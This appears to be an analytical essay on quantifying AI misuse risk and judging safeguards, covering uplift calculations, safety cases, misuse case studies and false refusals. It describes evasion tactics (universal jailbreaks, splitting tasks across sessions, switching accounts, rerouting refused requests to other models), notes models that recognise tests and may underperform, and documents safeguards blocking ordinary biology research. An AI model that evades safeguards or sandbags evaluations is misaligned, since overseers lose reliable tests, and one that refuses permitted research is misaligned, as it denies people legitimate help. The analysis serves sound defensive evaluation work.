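All the numbers in this example are invented. Half the actors invest 3 months, 40% invest 6 months and 10% invest 12 months. The safeguards double the time needed to reach any given point, as in the case above, so an actor who invests 3 months gets only as far as they would in 1.5 months with the unguarded AI. At that point, the chance of success is 0.1%.

| Time invested | Share of actors | Success without AI | Success with unguarded AI | Success with safeguarded AI |
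|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 6 months | 40% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Weighted average | | 0.14% | 1.55% | 0.45% |
| Uplift, as a share of aD | | | 1.41% | 0.31% |

Doubling the time needed removes 78% of the uplift. This more than halves the risk because, early in a project, the chance of success rises more than proportionally with time, so people who get half as far have much less than half the chance of success.

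To compare the result with a risk threshold, the developer has to estimate a, the number of attempts a year, and D, the damage per success. With ten attempts a year and $100 billion of damage per success, aD is $1 trillion, and the safeguards reduce the uplift from $14.1 billion a year to $3.1 billion. That is still above a threshold of $1 billion. With one attempt a year, the remaining uplift would be $310 million, which is below the threshold. The safeguards reduce the uplift by 78% in both cases, because a and D cancel out when the developer compares the AI with and without safeguards. A developer can therefore tell which of two safeguards is better without knowing a or D, but needs both to tell whether the better one meets the threshold.

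### Paying for each request or paying once

In the example, the actor has to do about three days of extra work for every answer, whereas a universal jailbreak requires extra work only once.

Suppose that finding a universal jailbreak takes three months, and that the chance of success rises in a straight line between the points in the table. Actors who spend only three months on the project use all of it finding the jailbreak and have no chance of success. Those who spend six months have three left, which gives them a 0.5% chance, the same as before. Those who spend a year have nine months left and a 3.5% chance, compared with 2% when every request took extra time. The total uplift is 0.41%. The total delay from slowing each request grows with the size of the project, but finding a universal jailbreak takes a fixed amount of time, so it hinders actors less the longer they are willing to work.

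Three months is also far longer than anyone has reported needing. The AI Security Institute's specialists take hours, and the one high-risk jailbreak against Anthropic's production classifiers took 30 hours. If a universal jailbreak takes one working week, or about a quarter of a month, the uplift in the example is 1.31%, so the safeguards remove only about 7% of the uplift. If someone then publishes the jailbreak, the safeguards remove none of it. Novices might need much longer than specialists to find a jailbreak, but even a delay of many hours can be small in a project lasting months.

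Fixing jailbreaks quickly can turn the one-off delay of finding one into a recurring delay. If a jailbreak takes a week to find and works for a week before the developer fixes it, an actor who needs continuous help has to spend every other week looking for a new one, which doubles the length of the project. This works only if the developer notices the jailbreak and the next one is as hard to find as the last.

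The average evasion cost can mislead too. If half the actors find a free jailbreak and the other half find none and carry on without AI, the uplift is about 0.7%, more than twice what it is when everybody's time doubles. Clymer and colleagues therefore treat E(r) as a range of possible costs with a probability for each.

### From an estimate to a safety case

An estimate could be low only because the red team was lazy or the specialists were optimistic. The developer therefore presents it as part of a safety case, which argues that the AI does not raise a class of risk above the threshold. In the version by Clymer and colleagues, ten supporting claims each need their own evidence.

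| Claim | Evidence the developer would offer |
|---|---|
| The AI can push this class of risk above the threshold only by helping novices along the route studied | Specialists' assessment of capability tests |
| The developer will correct the deployment within a month of seeing risk approach the threshold | Written procedures |
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Specialists' judgement |
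| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the product | A list of differences, with a reason why each is harmless |
| The red team is more skilled than novices on average, has equal resources and wants to succeed | Credentials, bonuses and no shares in the company |
| The AI behaves in tests as it will in use | Arguments that nobody has tampered with its training and that it isn't hiding its behaviour |
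| The estimates for bans and other separately tested safeguards are cautious | Another red team, with an allowance for illegal methods |
| The uplift calculation doesn't understate current risk | Specialists' judgement of its assumptions and inputs |
| The calculation also covers the next month if safeguards suddenly fail | Simulations, and specialists' judgement of their assumptions |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written procedures, and the lack of any outsider likely to remove them |

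If these claims hold and the estimated risk for the coming month is below the threshold, the overall claim follows. The estimate covers a month because the risk has to stay below the threshold for as long as the developer needs to react.

Red-teaming is expensive and produces a lot of data, but it mainly supplies one input to the risk estimate. Specialists still have to judge whether the requests are representative, whether the assumptions are cautious and whether the other inputs are right. A developer could improve its red-teaming without strengthening these parts of the case.

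Some of the evidence is also out of date. The first claim is plausible for an AI that is useful to novices but not to experts. Anthropic now says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a developer of such a model would need a separate case covering those attackers, with a different red team and a much larger budget. The sixth claim relied partly on the 2025 view that AI models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that a model which recognises an uplift trial may underperform in it. The developer would then underestimate p_pre, and the error would carry through every later step.

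The last claim has already failed in practice. The Next Web reported a gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the classifiers didn't cover one route to the model. The gap didn't involve a jailbreak or an outsider removing a safeguard. A developer that offered only the evidence in the table could have missed it, so developers should probably also have to list every way of reaching the model and show that the safeguards run on each.

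*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that high confidence in an overall claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. If a developer is 95% sure of each of ten claims, and the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. To be 95% sure of the whole, the developer would have to be about 99.5% sure of each. Independence is doubtful, since one overconfident team may have written all ten. Without that assumption, the chance that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. If a claim is false, the developer has less reason to believe the AI is safe, though the AI isn't necessarily dangerous.

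### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They acknowledge that some are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative. Some of the assumptions are easier to make conservative than others.

They assume that attempts are independent. Expected harm can be calculated without this assumption, because ten attempts with a 1% chance each produce 0.1 successes on average, whether or not they are connected. But when one person finds a jailbreak, everyone else's chances change. Suppose that in nine years out of ten no jailbreak leaks and the uplift is 0.31%, as in the table. In the tenth year one leaks on the first day, the developer never fixes it, and the uplift is 1.41%. The average uplift is then 0.42%, about a third higher than a developer would estimate from a quiet year, and the uplift in the bad year is four and a half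 times that of a quiet year.

The safety case partly addresses this by having the red team keep testing after release, so the measured difficulty of evasion should reflect any leaked method. But this depends on the red team finding the method about as soon as attackers do.

Another assumption is that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, so the number of attempts and the damage from each success stay fixed. This seems unlikely. People who would never have considered a project may start one if an AI makes it look feasible, and some may start even if the safeguards later defeat them. If the AI's availability doubled the number of attempts in the worked example, the uplift with safeguards would be 0.76% of the original aD, not 0.31%. It would more than double because the entire risk from the extra attempts counts as uplift, since none of them would have happened without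 the AI.

The best evidence on how AI changes risk comes from cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine scenarios and estimates that AI increases risk in seven. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contribute to the increase, and none is the main cause across the scenarios. These are modelled estimates rather than observations, and biology may be different, but they give little support to a calculation that includes only one of these factors.

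The assumption can also make the estimate of risk too high. The calculation treats bans as delays, but someone who loses an account and fears a visit from the police may abandon the project. Refusals may also discourage people sooner than the lost time alone would. It is hard to say whether these effects outweigh the extra attempts.

The calculation also assumes that actors make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Real people would adapt, for example by saving the AI for problems they can't solve elsewhere or by no longer using it. If the safeguards in the example quadrupled the time needed, people who invest a year would have a 0.5% chance of success with the AI, compared with 1% without it. The formula would then treat releasing the AI as reducing risk. A few people might waste months on jailbreaks that lead nowhere, but it would be rash to count on that.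 A safer calculation would use the higher of the two chances for each group of actors, so that no group's uplift could fall below zero.

The calculation also assumes that actors make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from making more. This is reasonable for someone who spends most of the day in a laboratory waiting for cells to grow, but less so for someone using an AI agent that can work through hundreds of steps overnight.

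### Quick harm, few requests and many routes

The remaining assumption is that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. It matters because the whole argument relies on delay, and a project that takes months gives a developer time to notice a jailbreak and respond. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, risk takes three months to cross the threshold after safeguards fail, so a month to respond is enough. They acknowledge that the developer probably couldn't respond in time to faster threats, and they leave that problem unsolved.

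The total delay also depends on how many answers someone needs. At three days per answer, someone who needs 60 answers loses six months, while someone who needs three loses nine days. In its arguments about biological weapons, Anthropic assumes a project that needs many answers. Its February 2026 risk report says the safeguards would still reduce risk if short interactions turned out to be enough, because the classifiers are meant to block brief help too and many jailbreaks seem to make answers worse. But Anthropic is less confident in that case.

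Cyberattacks have no laboratory stage, so they can be over within days, in which case a one-month grace period is of little use. They can also require few requests, because an attacker who already knows the target may need help with only one difficult step.

They can also take many routes, which is a problem for the mathematics as well as for the choice of test requests. Anterola and colleagues distinguish between steps that must all succeed and alternatives of which any one is enough. If an attacker can get into a network either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, the chance of getting in is

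> 1 − (1 − p_deception)(1 − p_flaw)

If each has a 20% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 36%. If safeguards reduce the first to 2% but do nothing about the second, the combined chance is still about 22%. A developer that tested only requests about deception would report that it had removed 90% of the danger, when it had removed about 40%. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the easiest requests, which is a sensible remedy if specialists can identify them in advance. Anthropic calls cybersecurity "particularly challenging" for safeguards and says there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

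The many routes in biology are less of a problem because an attacker has to complete several hard stages in succession. If someone has a 10% chance of making a workable plan and then a 1% chance of carrying it out, the overall chance is 0.1%. An AI that guaranteed a workable plan would raise the overall chance only to 1%. Anterola and colleagues warn that treating each stage as a single obstacle understates the risk, since some stages can be completed in more than one way. They also warn that laboratory automation may weaken the obstacles that now depend on manual skill.

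### Where the numbers could come from

Cyber risk is harder to contain by delay but much easier to estimate. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much AI would add to each. They measure capability with a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in six of ten runs. They estimate that making a model that capable available to the public through a programming interface would cause roughly $68 billion of extra harm a year.

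Safeguards and access controls would have to cut the model's effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under unrestricted public access to bring the estimated harm below $1 billion. That is far stricter than removing 78% of the uplift. But Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and call the results illustrative. They also leave out AI's benefits to defenders. About 73% of the estimated harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malicious software, where defenders probably gain a lot. Even if defence cancelled all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain. Their firmest conclusion is only that the harm from unrestricted public access would exceed $1 billion, which holds across the whole range of estimates for existing cybercrime.

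Their model represents the effect of safeguards as a single multiplier, but they had no measurements to set it from. Clymer and colleagues offer a way to obtain one, by measuring how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards and working out how many attackers would make that effort. The two approaches therefore fit together fairly well, at least for attacks slow enough that the effort of evasion matters.

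For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues decline to produce a figure for expected harm. They argue that none of the three main terms is observable, because sophisticated modern attacks have almost never happened. Nobody knows how many people would try, nobody has seen the whole chain of steps succeed, and the casualties are hypothetical. An incorrect estimate of phishing losses will eventually conflict with the data, but an incorrect estimate of bioterrorism may never do so. (Murray and colleagues are slightly more hopeful and point out that the absence of recent attacks does at least set an upper limit.)

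Other researchers have put numbers on the risk. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) estimates the chance that each step in an AI's instructions would work, multiplies the chances together, and weights the result by the casualties expected from the weapon. For the annual rate of attempts, it uses the number of mass murders in 2017, which it gives as 30. That figure is at least a count of real attacks, but most of the killers presumably had no interest in spending months in a laboratory. Small changes in the estimate for each step also change the result a lot. Instructions with 30 steps have a 21% chance of success if each step works 95% of the time, but a 4% chance if each works 90% of the time. A real person might also repeat a failed step, which would raise the chance of success.

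GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates how much the risk would rise if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. It draws on past cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. Starting from a change in what people can do is useful because a laboratory trial could in principle measure that change.

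Existing trials don't provide it yet. In one Anthropic trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%, according to Anthropic's February report. Using these scores as p_pre and p_none would be a mistake, because the report also says that all participants made critical errors. If any critical error makes a project fail, everyone's chance of success was zero, despite the difference in scores. If people can find and correct such errors later, the higher score may matter a great deal. Specialists have to judge which is closer to the truth.

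The baseline is also uncertain. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that variable biological data and the role of tacit knowledge make it hard to quantify how much AI adds, and that gaps in the evidence make credible baselines harder to set. Developers may also choose different baselines, so two of them could use the same formula and report very different uplifts for equally dangerous products. The trial of biological planning in the *Beam Model Technical Report* gave novices either Beam or another available model, Kimi K3, to test whether Beam helped more. This comparison replaces p_none in the uplift formula with Kimi K3's curve. If both models were as helpful as the unguarded AI in the worked example, Beam's uplift would be zero, even though either model would raise the average chance of success from 0.14% to 1.55%.

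### Is an uncertain estimate better than none?

Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that "an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model at all". They add that a developer should be cautious wherever the conclusion is sensitive to the model's details.

The alternative in use is to describe the risk in words. In May 2025 Anthropic interpreted its deployment standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes to harm. In February 2026 it judged its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible". This may well have been right, but the company must have had some view of how many people would try and how long they would persist, and a reader can't tell what it was or which part to dispute. Murray and colleagues make a related argument for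 numbers, which is that a forecast of "significant" damage can hardly be shown to be wrong, unlike a forecast of tenfold damage.

A sceptic could answer that a number can also make an estimate look more reliable than it is. If a and D could each be ten times too high or ten times too low, the highest possible value of their product is 10,000 times the lowest, and a developer that wants to release a model can choose inputs that make the risk look acceptable. Choosing cautious inputs doesn't fully solve this, because doubling each of five factors that are multiplied together makes the estimate 32 times as high, and a developer that did this every time would hold back safe models.

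The sceptic is right about the final figure but much less right about the rest of the calculation. The comparison between recurring and one-off effort doesn't depend on a or D, and neither does the finding that a week's delay hardly matters to someone who has a year. A developer can use results like these to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on stronger classifiers or faster repairs.

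The developer could publish the range of inputs over which its decision about release would stay the same. In the worked example, if each success causes $100 billion of damage, the expected damage from the safeguarded AI stays below $1 billion a year with three or fewer attempts. Someone who expects ten attempts could then accept all the developer's measurements and still oppose the release.

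## What shows that safeguards still work after release?

A risk estimate made before release depends on tests of one version of a product by at most a few hundred people. After release, millions of people may use the product and the developer keeps changing it, so an estimate that was right on the day of release can be wrong six months later.

### Why test results go out of date

Far more people look for weaknesses once a product is public. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would discover a particular jailbreak. A red team of 200 people with those odds would have about a 0.2% chance of finding it, while about 100 of ten million users would find it. Red-teamers are more skilled and try harder than ordinary users, but they would have to be enormously better to make up for being so few.

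A test in which people worked mostly by hand may overstate how long the same safeguards would hold up now, because attackers' tools improve. Anthropic says it has automated the search for jailbreaks in its own classifiers, and attackers can presumably automate some of it too.

After release, the developer may put a new model behind old classifiers or add features. It may also open another route to the model that the safeguards don't cover, as Anthropic did with its contractor platforms. Improvements need checking too, since a classifier retrained to stop new attacks may do worse against old ones.

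### Where fresh evidence comes from

The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues keeps testing its safeguards after release. Its red team can spend months looking for a way around them, and the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might pay. That price is useful evidence because it directly measures the cost of evading the safeguards.

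A drop in bounty reports is harder to interpret. If reports fall from ten a month to one, the safeguards may have improved, or participants may have lost interest or found a buyer who pays more. Readers can learn little from the number of reports unless the developer also says how many people were looking and for how long.

Monitoring shows what real users do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators follow leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. They work out what an actor was doing, ban the accounts, and use what they learn to strengthen the safeguards. After studying 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its probes to look for behaviour typical of the most dangerous actors.

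Developers can also measure how quickly they fix a jailbreak. The 24-hour updates in Clymer and colleagues' example are invented, not a record of any company's performance. Developers should count from the first harmful use of a jailbreak, because otherwise one that takes two months to notice a problem and a day to fix it could claim to respond within a day. The fix should also stop similar attacks. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of any jailbreak discovered and giving each to a different red-teamer. This produces many tests of the repair process from one discovery, which helps when discoveries are rare.

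They also recommend practising the response before release. For example, a developer could give a working jailbreak to a few trusted testers without warning the monitoring team, count the days until somebody notices, and compare the result with the longest acceptable delay.

### How long a developer has to respond

Clymer and colleagues estimate that number with a simulation in which imaginary novices start projects at random times. On a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the model helps everyone as much as it would without safeguards. Novices partway through a project keep their progress and continue at the faster pace. Averaging many runs gives the expected harm per year at each point in time.

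Risk is level before the jailbreak. It then rises quickly, though not instantly, because people still have to do the work, and eventually levels off at a higher value. In the published example, it crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer has promised to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access within a month, so it acts in time. (The published pseudo-code appears to count progress made before the jailbreak twice. If so, it would overstate the risk and understate the time available.)

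The three months follow from the inputs to the example. The worked example from the previous section, in which safeguards double the time a project takes, shows how much the inputs matter. Suppose again that each success causes $100 billion of damage and the threshold is $1 billion of added risk a year. If a universal jailbreak appears and the developer does nothing, the results are:

| Attempts per year | Added risk per year before the jailbreak | Time until it crosses $1 billion |
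|---|---|---|
| 1 | $310 million | About 4 months |
| 2 | $620 million | Just under 1 month |
| 3 | $930 million | About 4 days |

All three rows have the same jailbreak and the same projects, and differ only in starting risk. The developer that starts just below its threshold has almost no time to respond. A developer that takes a month to respond therefore needs its risk to be well below the threshold, rather than just under it, when it decides to release a model.

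The time available also depends on how long the projects take. If every project in the example took half as long, the four months would become two. A month is too slow for harm that takes only days, as some cyberattacks do.

A month can also be too slow if the developer is late to notice. The three months in the simulation start when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's one month starts only when it sees the risk rising. If a jailbreak circulates privately for ten weeks before the developer notices, a response that takes a month will come after the three months have passed.

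The simulation assumes that a jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to start projects. In the first row of the table, if the number of people starting projects doubled when the jailbreak appeared, risk would cross the threshold after three months instead of four. The effect is modest because nobody who starts after the jailbreak finishes in less than three months. In a field with shorter projects, the additional projects would raise risk much sooner.

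### Anthropic's biological cases

Some of the best public evidence from a live service comes from the misuse cases that Anthropic published on 10 September 2026 (date from The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*). They cover activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and five concern biology. Anthropic says the people involved in those five were working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. They were using Claude from places where the company doesn't offer it, and their research could have served either medicine or weapons.

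| Research | What the safeguards stopped | Help that Claude gave |
|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it more dangerous | Every exchange about the original grant application | Editing of later research documents |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Use of Anthropic's stronger models | Data analysis and study design, from weaker models |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Nothing | A complete grant application in about an hour |
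| Venom toxins, for painkillers but with paralytic targets too | Very little | Help with a database and design software |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Very little | Help with research and progress reports |

In the chikungunya case, the classifier worked, but the ban didn't keep the operator out for long. The blocked application led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian and military institutions. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts in May 2026. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through subscriptions in new names. The platform also began sending other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse. In Clymer and colleagues' account, the developer has to estimate how much delay a ban causes, and this case suggests that the delay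 can be a few days for an organised operator. A novice working alone might take longer to return, or give up.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical and that its better models would have helped substantially more. The company is judging its own product, but the estimate fits its tests of those models. This protection lasts only while the least protected model on sale is also a weak one, so if next year's cheapest model is as good at biology as this year's best, it will need the same classifiers.

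The poxvirus and toxin projects went ahead because the classifiers, which target novices and known weapons, didn't cover them. A red team working from a list of requests about known weapons would not have found this gap, however long it worked. A developer can therefore have good evidence that it meets its requirement for novices and still give experts help it later regrets.

Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for misuse. Because the search covered a fixed period and a defined group of users, it is a better guide to how common such work is than five cases that Anthropic chose as illustrations. But it covered only users whom the company had linked to those institutions.

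### The conventional-weapons cases

Anthropic also describes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four actors built weapons software and two gathered intelligence or bought goods. Besides the Yemeni rocket cell, the actors included one in China who used Claude to write a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, and freelancers in Russia who built software for a swarm of attack drones. That software could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. The freelancers tested it in simulation and loaded parts of it onto real hardware.

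Anthropic linked nine accounts to the freelancers, and eight of them had done only ordinary paid work. An investigator who looked at only one of those eight would have had no reason for concern. The actors who built weapons software also split the work across many sessions to hide its purpose. Anthropic has since introduced new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, so the cases are evidence about the earlier protections.

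In one of the cyber cases, a test that used only openly malicious requests would have shown a high refusal rate and missed most of the problem. Claude refused nine out of ten such requests from an Iranian actor who was building tools to spy on people in Iran, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor broke the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions.

Only one of the published cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Strong safeguards may be the reason. People may also have had less opportunity to misuse these models, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June 2026, near the end of the period, and restricts who can use Mythos. Or misuse may have been too well hidden to find. The published cases don't distinguish between these explanations.

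### What former members of Boko Haram described

Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria, who said they had taken part in AI misuse or seen it. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said that both main factions had used leading AI models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to seek help with explosives, weapons repair, tactics and reviewing attacks afterwards.

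Former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State described repeated training by foreign operatives between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Both factions created specialist AI units of five to 20 people each, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to the units, which sent back answers. The models sometimes refused, but trained members found ways round the refusals, asked the trainers for help or changed accounts.

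Most measurements of how hard safeguards are to evade, including Clymer and colleagues' curves, treat attackers as individuals. If the interviews are accurate, a faction needed only a few people who could evade the safeguards, and everyone else could use the results. Juelich wants developers to test their safeguards against trained groups that share methods and keep trying. A reasonable start would be to give a red team one member's notes from the previous month.

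The study is much weaker evidence of how much AI helped. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* reviewed all 93 pages and found no platform records or forensic evidence, and it reported that many central claims could not be independently verified. Juelich acknowledges these limits and says the interviews record what former members believed, which may differ from what AI achieved. One former fighter said the group had learned from AI to send 20 fighters where it once sent 200 and lost 60, but commanders might have learned this from the losses themselves.

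The former members described only conventional uses, although some said they were open to weapons that cause mass casualties. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, said in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that AI is more likely to improve what such groups already do than to give them new weapons. The study therefore suggests that safeguards failed to stop requests about ordinary explosives, but not that the stronger protections for biology failed.

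ASIS International says that most of the AI use dates from 2024, so it involved older products, and that AI companies claim to have improved their safeguards significantly since then. It doubts the claim, partly because models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases in tests by Tech Against Terrorism. But a refusal rate doesn't measure how long a trained group would need to get an answer, so it doesn't show whether Boko Haram would find current models harder to use.

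Juelich published her findings in July 2026, about three years after the training reportedly began. The companies may have known earlier. If they didn't, a promise to respond within a month of noticing would have made no difference for most of that time.

### Counting what nobody has detected

Detected cases can prove that a kind of failure happens, but the developer can't estimate how often it happens without knowing what share of cases it detects. If monitoring catches half of all serious misuse, five detected cases mean about ten in total, but if it catches 5%, they mean about 100. An increase in detected cases may come from more misuse or better monitoring.

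Developers usually publish only a selection of the cases they detect. Anthropic's cyber analysis covered 832 of the accounts it banned that year, chosen because they had enough detail for a thorough assessment of the attackers' techniques. Actors who left few traces are therefore probably underrepresented among the bans, and even more so in the analysis.

Former Boko Haram members named Claude among their tools, but none of Anthropic's six conventional-weapons cases was in Nigeria. A group's absence from a company's published cases is therefore poor evidence that the group isn't using its models. Anthropic didn't necessarily miss Boko Haram's use, because it published only selected cases and most of the use that Juelich describes came earlier.

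A developer could estimate its detection rate by comparing two sources of leads. Suppose monitoring finds 40 accounts involved in serious misuse, and outside tips lead to 20, including ten that monitoring had already found. Monitoring caught half of the accounts in the tips, so if it also catches half of the rest, there are about 80 in all. This assumes that the two sources are independent, but careful actors probably avoid both, so the true total would be higher. A developer could also have red-teamers imitate misuse on the live service and count how many the monitoring team finds, although the result would apply only to actors who behave like the red team.

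### Why an absence of attacks is weak evidence

Several years without an attack would be only very weak evidence that safeguards work, because such attacks would be rare even without safeguards.

Suppose that attacks happen independently, at a steady average rate. The chance of seeing none is then

> P(no attacks) = e^(−rate × years)

If attacks happen once a decade on average, the chance of three years without one is 0.74. If they happen once every fifty years on average, it is 0.94. Three years without an attack are therefore likely at either rate, and only about 1.27 times as likely at the lower one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the lower one at 56%. It would take about 29 years without an attack for the odds to reach ten to one in favour of the lower rate.

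Three years without an attack are, on their own, enough to rule out only a rate above about one attack a year, with 95% confidence. One attack a year would be too many for a weapon that could cause a pandemic.

Even these figures overstate the evidence that the safeguards work. Attackers haven't had three years with the current models, and a project that began soon after a model's release might not have finished. Four months without an attack favour the lower rate by only about 1.03 to 1. A single attack would be more informative, since exactly one in three years would favour the higher rate by nearly four to one. Investigators would still have to find out whether AI had helped.

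A low rate of attacks also has other causes. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that terrorist groups with close ties to local people have reason to avoid indiscriminate mass killing, because they depend on those people for recruits and resources. Groups that do want to kill on that scale still need materials and organisation. These obstacles kept attacks rare before chatbots existed. If they are still the main thing preventing attacks, attacks would be rare even if the safeguards were useless.

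Events that come before an attack are more common than attacks, so counting them would reveal a difference sooner. Suppose that for every attack, 100 people get sustained, dangerous help from a model. The two rates then correspond to 30 and six such people in three years. If the developer had found nearly all of them, a count of six would almost rule out the higher rate. If it had found only a fifth, the higher rate would also produce a count of about six.

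## How much legitimate work may safeguards block?

A criterion for success needs to limit both harmful answers and false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request. If it counted only harmful answers, a model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless to a student asking how vaccines work or a company trying to make one.

Anthropic came close to this extreme in 2026, when it launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked" and passed the blocked queries to a less capable model (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic argues that it would otherwise have had to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure. Users also still got an answer, so they lost only the difference between the two models. That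 difference is small for someone asking about a symptom, but it may be the whole reason someone designing a drug would use the better model.

### Ten harmful requests in a million

Suppose again that one biology request in 100,000 is harmful, so a developer that receives a million gets ten harmful ones. (These numbers are all invented.) Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It stops nine harmful requests and blocks about 5,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 550 for each harmful request stopped. A classifier that caught all ten with the same false alarm rate would still block about 500 for each, so the developer can improve this ratio much more by reducing false alarms.

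One way to do so is to send flagged requests to a slower, more accurate check before blocking them. Suppose this second check confirms 90% of the harmful requests it receives and clears 98% of the legitimate ones. The developer could then make the first classifier more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of harmful requests but flags 5% of legitimate ones.

| Arrangement | Legitimate requests sent to second check | Legitimate requests blocked | Harmful requests stopped, out of 10 |
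|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | None | 5,000 | 9 |
| Same classifier, then second check | 5,000 | 100 | About 8 |
| More suspicious classifier, then second check | 50,000 | 1,000 | About 9 |

The last arrangement stops about as many harmful requests as the single classifier, with a fifth of the false refusals. But it needs 50,000 extra checks, which would take human reviewers more than 4,000 hours at five minutes each, so the second check has to be mostly automatic, as it is in Anthropic's production system. The layers also need to make different mistakes. If both react to the word "virus", the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

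A low refusal rate per request can still be a serious problem for scientists. An AI agent running a long analysis might make 100 requests in a row. If each has a 0.5% chance of a false refusal, independently of the others, the safeguards will interrupt the job about 39% of the time. False refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly. If virologists send 10,000 of a million requests and receive half of the 5,000 false refusals, the safeguards block a quarter of their requests and only about 0.25% of everyone else's. Anthropic's very low refusal rates for general traffic could hide a difference like this.

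Whether 5,000 false refusals are too many depends on what they cost. If each one wastes $20 of somebody's time, they cost $100,000 in total, or about $11,000 for each harmful request stopped. If a disaster would do $100 billion of damage, this is worth paying when each harmful answer has more than a one in nine million chance of causing it. Refusing all biology would stop the tenth harmful request too, but the additional 995,000 false refusals would cost about $20 million. That is worth paying only if the chance is above one in 5,000. And $20 is surely too low for people who lose the model altogether, since some of them would have used it to find treatments.

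### What researchers have run into

Most public evidence about false refusals consists of complaints. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, SC Media reported that users had seen its safeguards flag ordinary programming, structural biology and teaching material on cybersecurity. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, filed more than 30 such complaints in April 2026. That is a tiny number for a popular product, but most people who are refused probably rephrase or give up without reporting it.

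*Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, gives more detail. A genomics researcher says OpenAI's Codex agent stopped during an overnight job in August, and that they had reported essentially the same problem a year earlier. Another post describes a refusal to say whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus replicates. An immunology student in the United States reports limits on half of their work, and a diabetes researcher says GPT-6 Astra pauses for an extra check at every turn. Nobody has verified these accounts, and people who have no trouble rarely post. But OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers".

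In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what Fable 5's classifier should block, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

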